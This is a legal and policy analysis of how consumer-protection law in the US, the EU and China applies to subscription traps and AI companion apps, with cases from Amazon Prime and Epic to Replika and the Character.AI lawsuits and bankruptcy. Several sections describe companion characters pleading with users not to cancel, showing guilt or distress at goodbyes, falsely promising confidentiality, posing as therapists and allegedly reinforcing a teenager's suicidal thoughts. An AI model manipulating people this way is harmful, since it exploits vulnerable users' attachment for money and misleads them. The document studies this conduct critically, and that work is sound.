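The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans practices that fall short of professional standards and are likely to distort consumers' decisions substantially. Regulators assess how a practice would affect the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious, and don't have to calculate anyone's losses. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice added that this standard allows for the possibility that biases impair a person's decisions.

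A stricter standard protects vulnerable people. If a trader could have foreseen that a practice was likely to affect only an identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, regulators judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. The directive doesn't mention loneliness, but the European Commission's 2021 guidance treats the list of vulnerabilities as open-ended.

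The directive also bans aggressive practices, including undue influence, which means using a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Regulators can consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a serious misfortune or imposed burdensome barriers to ending a contract. The directive always prohibits telling customers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. A character that says it will cease to exist if the user cancels makes a similar appeal, but the ban covers the trader's livelihood and probably wouldn't apply to a fictional character's survival.

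Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, sounds even more relevant. It bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise substantially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts it had verified.

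Three limits make Article 25 less useful against companion apps:

- It covers only platforms that distribute users' content to the public. Character.AI, where people publish characters for others, might qualify, but a private chat with a single Replika companion probably wouldn't.
- Most small companies are exempt, and many companion apps come from tiny developers.
- It doesn't apply to practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers, which include most tricks a company uses to sell things to consumers.

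The older directive is therefore likely to matter more.

### Epic Games: charges at the press of a button

Epic Games makes *Fortnite*, a free game that sells costumes and other items for an in-app currency. The FTC alleged that confusing and inconsistent buttons led players to buy things with a single press, for example while trying to preview an item. Children could spend money without a parent's consent, and Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their credit card companies.

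The FTC treated both the charges and the lockouts as unfair practices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *FTC Announces $520 Million in Penalties for Fortnite Game Maker* reports that some employees had raised concerns and that millions of consumers had complained. Epic Games settled in December 2022 for $245 million in refunds. It also paid a $275 million penalty in a separate children's privacy case.

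The order requires Epic to get a customer's express consent before each charge. According to *Ready, Aim, Fire* (2022), the law firm Venable's account of the settlement, canceling a charge must also be as simple as making it. The order bans Epic from locking customers out for disputing charges.

That last ban would matter more in a companion app. A *Fortnite* player who loses an account loses costumes and friends' contacts, but a companion user would lose the character and its saved memories. Someone deeply attached to a character might accept a wrongful charge rather than risk that loss. An unfairness case over such a threat would be fairly simple, because the injury is financial and the company has made the money harder to recover.

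### Amazon Prime: $2.5 billion and a simpler exit

The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent in Prime, which costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and had deliberately made it hard to cancel. MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules* reports that the company called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Ho (2025) reports in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations* that customers had to confirm on three pages that they wanted to cancel. Amazon changed the process shortly before the FTC sued in 2023.

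The FTC relied on both ROSCA and Section 5. Days before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing information before disclosing all of Prime's terms. Courthouse News reports that Amazon said it disclosed the terms and got consent at the same time, but the judge found that this argument conflicted with the law's text. He left the question of whether cancellation was simple to be decided at trial, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon settled on September 25, 2025, the second day of the trial according to Alston & Bird (2025), so the court never decided how much friction the law allows.

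Amazon agreed to a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, neither admitting nor denying most of the allegations. Smith (2025), in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, quotes its statement that the company and its executives "have always followed the law". The terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025). Amazon must:

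- show the price and the automatic renewal on the sign-up page
- offer a plain button for declining Prime, instead of one that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping"
- let people cancel through the same medium they used to sign up, without making it difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming

Refunds are capped at $51 per person, less than four months of Prime at the current monthly price. Customers who signed up through the disputed pages and barely used Prime were due an automatic payment, while others had to file a claim. Any money left over goes back to Amazon. The FTC called this full relief, but someone who unknowingly paid for a year would recover little more than a third of the current annual fee.

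The settlement may not have cost Amazon enough to deter other companies of its size. California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* reports that Amazon's subscriptions brought in more than $12 billion in one quarter, so the settlement equals less than three weeks of that revenue. Amazon also said the order largely matched the process it had used for years. For a companion company, a proportionate sum would be tiny, but the changes to its sign-up and cancellation pages could matter a good deal.

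Internal documents strengthened the FTC's case. One employee had written that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world". To win a civil penalty under ROSCA, the FTC must show that a company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law. A companion company's A/B test records could provide similar evidence if they show that staff knew a page was trapping people.

### Genesis Tech and the missing cancellation rule

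In June 2026, the FTC sued 15 companies and eight people behind Genesis Tech, a smaller subscription seller with affiliates in Cyprus and Delaware that offers fitness apps, PDF tools, horoscopes and psychic chats. According to the complaint, five of its products brought in nearly $250 million between early 2023 and mid-2025. The FTC alleges that Genesis Tech hid renewal terms, added charges without consent and made customers explain why they wanted to cancel. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes a $1.99 charge that turned into $45 a month.

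Davis+Gilbert's *FTC Continues Crackdown on Subscription Businesses* (2026) dates the complaint against Genesis Tech to June 2. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Cracks Down on Alleged Quarter Billion Dollar Subscription Trap Enterprise* (2026) reports that the FTC announced it on June 17, along with a court order temporarily halting the alleged practices. The order is not a final ruling that the company broke the law.

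Davis+Gilbert concludes that the FTC now examines the whole path from the first advertisement to cancellation, so a clear notice on the payment page may not make up for earlier misleading messages. This approach would be relevant to a companion app that offers a free relationship and reveals what it costs to continue only after the user has formed a bond. But requiring companies to disclose prices earlier would not necessarily limit how attached users become.

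The FTC alleges that Genesis Tech kept launching products, registering companies and opening new payment accounts, which helped it avoid fraud monitoring. Companion apps are just as easy to relaunch, which strengthens the case for acting through app stores and perhaps payment processors.

The FTC had tried to set a clearer standard for everyone with its October 2024 "click to cancel" rule, which would have required canceling to be as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis, but the court did not decide whether the rule was a good one. The FTC has since restarted the rulemaking process. Revera's *FTC Halts Eight-App Subscription Network* dates the restart to January 2026, while The Next Web's *FTC shuts down $250 million subscription scam network* dates it to March.

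Even that rule might have allowed a character to plead with a subscriber who was trying to cancel. An earlier draft would have required sellers to ask customers whether they wanted to hear offers or reasons to stay before presenting any, but the FTC dropped this from the final version. For companion apps, restoring that requirement could matter more than reducing the number of clicks, because a user could decline to hear any appeal without having to refuse the character directly.

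### When the interest was fake

In four cases, the FTC alleged that a company used a person's apparent interest in the customer to sell paid features.

| Service | Source of the messages, as alleged | What customers paid to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley Madison | The company's fake profiles | Send messages and chat | Settled in 2016 with $1.6 million paid |
| Match.com | Accounts it suspected of fraud | See who had written and reply | Judge dismissed this claim in 2022 |
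| NGL | The company, posing as people users knew | Find out who had written | Settled in 2024 for $5 million |
| Sendit | The company, posing as people users knew | Find out who had written | Sued in 2025, company denies the basis of the claim |

**Ashley Madison** is a dating site for people seeking affairs. The FTC alleged that until August 2014, its operators used fake profiles of women to lure customers, including 19 million Americans, into paying. Kelley Drye's *One Less Regulator Affair for AshleyMadison.com* puts the number of fake profiles at 24,414, with employees writing the messages. The case also covered a large data breach and a $19 deletion service that left some customer data in place.

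The court order set an $8.75 million judgment but suspended most of it, leaving the company to pay about $1.6 million, half of it to states. The $1.6 million comes to less than nine cents for each of the 19 million Americans. Fortune (2016) reports that the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

**Match.com** let people join for free but made them subscribe to answer messages. When a nonsubscriber received one, Match sent an email with lines such as "You caught his eye". The FTC alleged that accounts Match had already flagged as likely frauds triggered millions of these notices, while Match protected paying customers from emails from such accounts. Match's own analysis counted 499,691 subscriptions bought within 24 hours of such a notice over about two years. Some of those people would probably have subscribed anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many sales the notices caused.

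The judge permanently dismissed this FTC claim, according to the court docket on PacerMonitor. Advertising Law Updates' *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims* explains that Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what others post, protected Match because its users had written the underlying messages. Match's $14 million settlement in 2025 covered separate FTC allegations that it hid the conditions of a guarantee, locked out customers who disputed charges and made canceling difficult. Match admitted no liability, as Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025) reports.

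A companion company would have a weaker claim to this protection, because its own model writes the messages. But it could argue that a user created the character, or that the model only continued what the user had started. The law is unsettled, and the Match decision came from a single trial court.

**NGL and Sendit**, both popular with teenagers, let people send anonymous messages. The FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney alleged that NGL wrote fake messages and falsely promised that subscribers would learn who had sent them. KOAA's *Anonymous messaging app allegedly sent 'fake' messages, exposed kids to 'cyberbullying'* gives examples, including "Are you straight?" and "I know what you did". The subscription cost up to $9.99 a week, according to an FTC consumer alert, and many buyers thought they were paying only once. The settlement banned NGL from offering the app to anyone under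 18. *$4.5M NGL Labs Settlement Ends FTC Case Over Alleged Fake Messages* (2026) describes a $4.5 million refund program.

The Justice Department makes similar allegations against Sendit's maker, Iconic Hearts, over millions of messages that were often provocative, romantic or sexual. According to the FTC, the company itself generated many of the messages that appeared to come from users' friends. MLex's *Sendit messaging app moves to dismiss US FTC's COPPA lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company, in its motion to dismiss, argued that the government had copied its allegations from the NGL case without facts to show that Sendit did the same.

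All four cases depend on users' false belief about who was interested in them. A man who paid to answer a woman on Ashley Madison got nothing he wanted if she didn't exist, whereas a Replika user knowingly pays to talk to software. The cases would apply directly if a companion app passed off its characters as people. They help much less when a company discloses that a character is artificial but has it act as though it loves the user.

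### European rules for in-app currency

Hidden prices are easier to regulate than emotional attachment. In March 2025, the EU's network of national consumer authorities published principles on currencies in video games. A game should show what an item costs in real money, avoid chains of currencies that obscure the price, and let players buy only as much currency as they need. Players should also get clear information and fair terms, and have 14 days to return currency they haven't spent. Under the last principle, game design should respect players' vulnerabilities, particularly children's.

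An app following these principles would show a price of about $3.50 for the 350-coin jacket in the earlier example and let the user buy exactly 350 coins. The *Genshin Impact* settlement similarly required one company to sell loot boxes directly for real money.

The principles aren't binding and are written for games, but they interpret consumer laws that also apply to other sellers, so authorities could use much the same reasoning against a companion app. A company could display the real-money price as the cost of buying the coins, which would answer a possible objection that the price misleads users who earned theirs through daily rewards.

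On the same day, the authorities announced an action against Star Stable, a Swedish company whose online horse game is popular with children. They alleged that it directly urged children to buy things, pressured them with time limits, gave unclear information about its currency and failed to ensure that influencers disclosed their advertising. The Swedish Consumer Agency led the action, and the company had a month to propose changes. EU law always bans direct appeals to children to buy, so the authorities didn't need to prove that each appeal had worked. A companion AI character that asks a child for a gift could break the same rule.

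### A character pleads with a subscriber

Suppose a user has paid $19.99 a month for a companion app for a year and taps "cancel". The next screen shows the character's face and the words "Please don't go. I will miss you." Below the message are two equally clear buttons, "Stay" and "Cancel subscription". The user taps "Stay" and cancels three months later, after paying about $60 more.

To prove **injury** under the unfairness test, the FTC would have to show that the plea, rather than a change of mind, caused people to keep paying. The best evidence would be an A/B test. If 90% of 50,000 people who see a neutral screen cancel, but only 84% of 50,000 who see the plea do, the plea has kept 3,000 extra subscribers. At $60 each, they would pay $180,000. If a third of them are glad they stayed, the injury is about $120,000, which may be substantial in total even though each person loses little.

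Nobody has published a test of whether pleading increases renewals, and it may not, since the farewell experiments suggest that claims of hurt can also put users off. The user's guilt or sadness would not ordinarily count without a financial loss or other tangible harm.

**Avoidability** is probably the company's strongest point. The cancel button is visible, and someone who subscribed through an app store can usually cancel in the phone's settings without seeing the character. The FTC could answer that the plea is itself an obstacle because it uses a bond the company spent a year building. It could cite the dance studios, whose customers were also free to say no. But the FTC's 1980 statement limits its power over undue influence to coercive practices that cause significant injury. One sentence above a working button is unlikely to qualify. Ten pleas in a row, or one that mentions the user's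 recent bereavement, would come much closer to qualifying.

The **benefits** depend on whether a court counts the whole app or only the plea. The company might win easily if the comfort of the whole app counts, but it has a much weaker case if only the plea does, because the user could enjoy the same companion without being begged to keep paying. In the FTC's 2014 case against Apple over children's in-app purchases, the majority took the narrower view and one commissioner dissented. The narrower view seems right here. The plea might remind a hesitant user what they would lose, but a neutral notice could do that too, and switching the plea off would cost the company almost nothing.

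**Deception** requires a false belief. "I will miss you" is false if the character has no feelings, but a user who knows this may be moved without being misled, as people are by a film. The company could also call the line puffery. The FTC's best reply would be a survey in which a substantial share of subscribers believed the character would suffer and said this affected whether they canceled. The claim would then be misleading and material. Some users do hold mixed beliefs, like the Replika user quoted earlier who knew the character was a program but feared that it would be alone.

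Claims about the service are easier to test than claims about feelings. If the character says "I'll be deleted tonight" when the company will keep the account for a year, the statement is false whether or not machines can be conscious, and it could easily persuade someone to keep paying. The same goes for a false promise that conversations are private.

The company's best defense is that the user asked for this. People pay for a character that cares about them, and one that answered a breakup with a form message would be a poor product. The company could add that adults are entitled to enjoy fiction, that the cancellation button works, and that no one has shown that the character's plea costs users money. This defense works well for what a character says in conversation, but it is weaker on the cancellation page, where the user is dealing with the company about a bill and hasn't asked for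 role-play. Still, on these facts the company would probably win an unfairness or deception case in the United States.

ROSCA might be a better basis for a case, because the FTC wouldn't have to prove injury or a false belief, only that the way to cancel wasn't simple. The plea described here adds one screen, which may not be enough. If the user had to reply to the character before the button appeared, the case would resemble the allegation that Genesis Tech made customers explain themselves. The Amazon order's definition of a "Save Offer" includes any "reason to retain an agreement", which would cover a character's plea, but the order doesn't ban such offers and binds only Amazon.

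European regulators could treat the plea as undue influence. They would have to show that the company used its power over the relationship to limit the user's ability to decide, but they would not have to show how much money users lost. The Court of Justice has interpreted undue influence as pressure that forces the consumer's will, so a single plea might fall short too. The case would be stronger if the user was vulnerable or the company knew the user was in crisis.

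The same words are harder to challenge in an ordinary late-night chat. ROSCA doesn't apply when someone is only trying to end a conversation, and a user who stays another half hour may lose sleep but no money. In Europe, under the Commission's guidance, continuing to use a service is a decision that consumer law protects. This gives regulators there a way to challenge pleas to keep talking, even when no payment is involved.

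## How regulators and courts have treated companion apps

Most legal action against companion apps has concerned children, privacy or physical safety. Several complaints also allege that companies profit by making users dependent on a character, but none of the main cases has produced a ruling on that allegation.

| Action | Legal basis | Main wrong alleged | Is attachment for profit part of it? |
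|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Replika | Data protection | Unlawful use of data, no age checks | No |
| Complaint to the FTC about Replika | Deception and unfairness | Unsupported health claims, design that creates dependence | **Yes** |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Product liability, negligence, consumer law | A design that led to a child's death | Partly |
| Kentucky against Character.AI | Consumer and data law | Danger to children | Partly |
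| Pennsylvania against Character.AI | Medical licensing | Characters posing as doctors | No |

### Italy's fine

In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million for three breaches of EU data protection law. When the authority intervened in 2023, Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, its privacy notice was inadequate, and the company had no way to check ages, although it said it excluded minors. The authority also found fault with the age checks Luka added later and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

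The authority did not have to decide whether Replika's bond with its users was harmful or whether Luka made money from it, since a recipe chatbot with the same privacy notice and lack of age checks could have broken the same rules.

The inquiry into training could matter more. EU law requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, including training a model on conversations. A company that couldn't lawfully use intimate chats this way would lose the data it needs for engagement training. It could still ask users for consent, which people who trust a character may readily give.

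### A complaint about dependence, and the FTC's questions

In January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that its developer, Luka, advertised mental health benefits it couldn't support and promoted the paid version during emotional conversations. They also alleged that Luka designed its characters to make users emotionally dependent, for instance by having the characters send intimate messages early on.

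The allegation about advertising is easier to prove because it requires only the ads and the research Luka relied on. The allegation about dependence is harder because the FTC's position is that emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Someone would also have to show that dependent users paid for months they regretted. The FTC can demand a company's payment records to investigate this, but advocacy groups can't.

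In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information: Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Luka did not receive an order. The FTC asked how each company makes money from user engagement, how it develops and approves characters, how it tests for harm before and after release, and what it does with personal data. The agency said it was concerned about children and teenagers.

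The FTC is right to ask about engagement, but most of the companies that received its orders earn little of their income from companions. Only Character.AI's maker centers its business on companionship and role-play, and it has since gone bankrupt. The orders don't accuse anyone of breaking the law or require any company to change its product. The FTC's comparable study of social media and video streaming began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

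### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

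Emotional attachment is central to the lawsuit, mainly as an alleged cause of death. The plaintiff's lawyers argued that the character's human-like design was a product defect, like a faulty brake. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the app could be treated as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations.

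One of the surviving claims was for unjust enrichment, which seeks the return of money that a defendant can't fairly keep. That claim could have led a court to examine how the company profited from Sewell's use. But a teenager's subscription brings in about $10 a month, while damages for a death can run to millions. The lawsuit therefore gave Character.AI a much stronger reason to prevent deaths than to change how it earned money from its other users.

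Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others brought by families, on terms that are not public. Jones reports that Garcia's case was dismissed in October. No jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court decided whether designing for attachment can be a defect.

The lawsuits probably influenced the product. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chats for under-18s, a step it called "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Questions from regulators and a new California law on companion chatbots also gave the company reason to act.

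### State attorneys general

In August 2025, attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions wrote to companies including Luka, Chai and Nomi, demanding better protection for children, PPC Land reports. Kentucky then sued Character.AI's maker on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

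The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) comes closer to describing a business model than Garcia's does. It alleges that the company designed characters to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing", and took in millions of dollars while failing to protect them. It also alleges that the app offers children a false relationship that preys on their inability to tell real friends from artificial ones.

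Most of the harms Kentucky lists would be just as serious in a free app. They include sexual conversations, encouragement of self-harm and drug use, and mental health advice from characters calling themselves therapists. Kentucky also argues that children can easily evade the ban on open-ended chats for minors by entering a false birthdate. According to FKKS, a law firm, the state also claims that the company collected children's data without parental consent and repurposed user data to improve its model.

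Kentucky's choice of remedies focuses more on the money. State AG Report lists civil penalties and disgorgement, which would make the company give up what it gained from breaking the law. Calculating that gain would require working out how much revenue came from the unlawful conduct. That could put on the public record how spending relates to dependence, which no companion company has disclosed.

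Pennsylvania has taken a narrower route, with its State Board of Medicine, which licenses the state's doctors, filing a petition against the company. The case follows wider concern about characters that present themselves as doctors and therapists. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) also describes this concern. A licensing case is simpler because the board only has to prove that the service presented an unlicensed character as a professional, not that anyone became attached. If the board succeeds, the app would lose its fake psychiatrists but keep its romantic companions.

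Officials have good reasons to rely on laws about children's data and medical licenses. These laws are well established, judges understand them, and few voters object to them. An attorney general who sued over an adult's unhappy dependence on a chatbot would have to prove an injury that researchers still struggle to measure.

### What the new American laws require

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the character for a human, the company must disclose that it is artificial. The company must also publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the character isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the character from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual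 conduct.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is larger, plus legal fees. If 10,000 users each proved an injury from one violation, the company would owe at least $10 million, nearly two months of Character.AI's peak revenue. That liability is substantial, but it applies only to breaches of the law's duties, none of which forbids making a user dependent.

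An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep a chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use it more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

The clause addressed the right problem but was badly drafted. As the comparison with loot boxes showed, unpredictable replies are part of any conversation, so a company could hardly know which good reply counted as a "reward". The words about encouraging more use were even broader, because better-written characters and bug fixes also encourage more use. A narrower clause could have covered daily coins, random draws and scheduled notifications, all of which a company controls and a regulator can check.

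Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably cause certain harms, including by putting engagement ahead of the required safeguards. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might amount to banning the products for minors altogether.

New York's law requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. They must also remind users of any age that they aren't talking to a person, and repeat the reminder at least every three hours during continuing use. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

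With a three-hour interval, even quite heavy users could miss the mid-conversation reminder. Someone who talks to a character for two hours every night, the average that Character.AI reported, would never see it.

**Washington State went furthest.** Its HB 2225, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. The examples in the law include:

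- showing distress, loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave or delete the account
- discouraging breaks
- praising the user excessively to build attachment
- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

The first item describes what researchers recorded in the farewell audit, and the last describes making money from attachment. Users can sue under the state's general consumer protection law. That same year, Oregon passed a companion chatbot law that also lets injured people sue.

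Washington's restrictions on these techniques protect only minors. A company that has shut minors out gets most of its revenue from adults, so it could comply without losing much money. An adult who hears "Please don't leave, I need you" would have to rely on the older law on unfair and deceptive practices.

### Free speech and overreach

Character.AI argued in Garcia's case that the First Amendment protects what its characters say and that users have a right to receive it. American courts had rejected earlier suits that blamed songs and role-playing games for suicides. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and rejected the argument that interactivity made games less worthy of protection.

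Judge Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a language model's output is speech. She thought the company had not explained why a model's words should count as speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, urged an appeal, but the case settled before an appeals court ruled on the question.

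The free speech group has the stronger argument on the general question of whether chatbot text is protected speech. People write the characters, choose the prompts and read the replies for the ideas in them. If chatbot text had no protection, a state could forbid a chatbot from criticizing the governor. But constitutional protection for a conversation doesn't make every practice around it lawful, just as a newspaper's freedom of speech doesn't allow it to charge a reader's card after the reader cancels.

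The laws therefore differ in how vulnerable they are to a free-speech challenge. A rule about cancellation buttons or unauthorized charges barely restricts speech. A required notice that a character is artificial is a short factual disclosure, which courts often let governments require of businesses. Washington's list is more vulnerable because it restricts what a character may say. A court that treats the character's output as fully protected speech would demand a very strong justification and a close fit between the rule and the harm.

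Defenders of such rules can reply that the state is regulating a sales technique used on children, not an opinion. Novelists could still write desperate farewell scenes for teenagers to read. Defenders can also cite a 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's restrictions on addictive social media feeds for minors. But that decision concerned feeds, not a chatbot's words, so it helps most with rules on notifications, rewards and default settings.

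Age checks also raise a privacy objection, because a company can't reliably keep children out without collecting information about every user. A leak that linked someone's government ID to a record of their sexual fantasies would be dangerous. The states respond that asking users to type in a birthdate protects nobody. Both points are true, but the privacy risk is smaller if a separate service checks age and tells the company only whether the user is old enough.

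A law that makes companion apps expensive to run or legally risky may lead companies to withdraw them from adults who enjoy and benefit from them. Given China's experience, this concern is more than hypothetical.

### China's rules and Europe's high thresholds

China regulates emotional dependence more directly than any American state. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft barred companies from aiming to addict users, control them psychologically or replace human contact when designing these services. It also required companies to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and have a person take over when a user threatened suicide.

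The final rules took effect in July 2026 and led to the closures that separated users such as Li Linlin from their companions. A ban on designing for dependence leaves a company unsure how much warmth the law allows, and a company for which companions are a side business may close them rather than risk breaking the rules. Specific rules, such as requiring that users can leave easily, are less likely to cause closures.

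The EU's AI Act contains a ban that sounds as if it were written for companion apps. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several conditions are met:

- The technique materially distorts a person's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
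- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The technique only needs to have this effect, even if the company didn't intend it. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from reinforcement learning on human feedback. So a company might not avoid liability by showing that no employee wrote the plea. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

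The harm condition will exclude most of what researchers have documented. A slightly longer goodbye or a few unwanted months of a subscription doesn't look like significant harm to one person. A character that talked a user out of seeking help during a crisis could meet the test. So might one that isolated a user over many months, since the Act covers harm that builds up over time. The main difficulty would be proving that the character caused the harm, as it was for Garcia.

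A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This clearly covers children, but loneliness isn't listed. The Act's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. A lawyer could argue that severe isolation is a social situation, but a company would have a strong counterargument.

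The Digital Fairness Act could fill some of this gap. The Commission has been preparing it to update EU consumer law on dark patterns, addictive design, subscriptions and in-app currency. A public consultation ran from July to October 2025, and the Commission scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then negotiate a text, so companies are unlikely to face binding duties under it for several years. In November 2025, a nonbinding Parliament resolution called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, again focusing on minors.

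### Who gets the conversations when the company fails?

When Character.AI went bankrupt, American officials could ask a judge to put conditions on its sale without having to prove that the company had broken the law.

Character.AI owed more than $50 million when it filed for Chapter 11 in October 2026, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It planned to auction its assets, starting with the license that Disney had offered to buy. Disney's offer was a turnaround from the previous year, when it sent a letter, quoted in Kentucky's complaint, that demanded the removal of its characters and called some of the chatbots "harmful and dangerous to children".

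Two days after the filing, 39 states and Washington, D.C. told the court what they expected of any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining notice of interest*, describes six of their nine conditions:

- age checks that don't rely only on a birthdate the user enters
- no characters posing as licensed professionals
- consent before the company processes sensitive data
- advertising opt-outs that apply to the whole account
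- limits on using chats for advertising or to train models
- a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale

None of these six would stop a character from begging a user to stay. The limit on training bears most directly on the business model, because it could restrict how a new owner learns from conversations what keeps people talking. Jones notes that the company discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions. This partly resolves the earlier uncertainty about its methods, but doesn't establish that the company rewards its models for engagement.

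The states had less bargaining power than their number suggests. Rijo reports that the company's previous banker had approached about 28 potential buyers and received one proposal, which the company didn't consider workable. Costly conditions might have driven away the last bidder. The app would then have closed, and 12 million people would have lost their characters.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's draft contract for buyers contained none of the nine conditions. Under the draft, an attorney general's investigation also would not count as a serious problem with the business. At a hearing on October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules.

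#### A promise of confidentiality

The sharpest dispute was over the chats. Since 2005, US bankruptcy law has limited the sale of personal data that a company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer. The court must first hold a hearing and receive advice from an independent ombudsman. The rule followed an attempt by the failed toy seller Toysmart to sell customer data it had promised never to share.

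Character.AI's maker argued that its policy already allowed it to transfer user chats in the bankruptcy sale, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous". Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the office also quoted a chatbot telling a user it would share nothing without "explicit permission". Jones describes another test in which a character posing as a therapist promised that everything would stay "just between you and me".

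No court has decided whether a character's promise binds the company behind it. Such a promise should carry some weight, because a person deciding whether to confide in a character is far more likely to ask the character than to read a privacy policy, and the company profits when the answer is reassuring.

The judge did not require an ombudsman at the October hearing, but he had ordered one by November 18, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, Nguyen's (2026) announcement for Oregon's attorney general. By then, the company had chosen Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million, as the opening bidder for the app. The LLC had been incorporated one day before the company selected it, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The agreement neither required the buyer to keep existing privacy protections nor limited how it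 could use or resell the data.

By November 24, the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. They objected that the sale would hand over chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. At a minimum, they wanted the sale to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. They also asked the court to exclude models trained on such data, citing cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for example, WW International had to destroy algorithms built with data from children who used its weight-loss program.

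According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the states also worried that a new owner could reverse Character.AI's limits on minors, because those limits were voluntary.

In the latest ruling on the bidder, in the last week of November, the judge approved Smirks and Pangs' offer as the opening bid on condition that the company name its backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

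#### The auction

Competing bids raised the price of Character.ai's app and ongoing business at a bankruptcy auction on December 1. Smirks and Pangs won with a package worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its license for $20 million. The judge still has to approve both deals at a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

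The cash price is about $2 per monthly user. It equals less than five months of revenue at the company's peak and would cover about three months of recent losses. A new owner will need to cut costs or earn more from each user quickly, so it matters that no known condition governs how it may sell to them.

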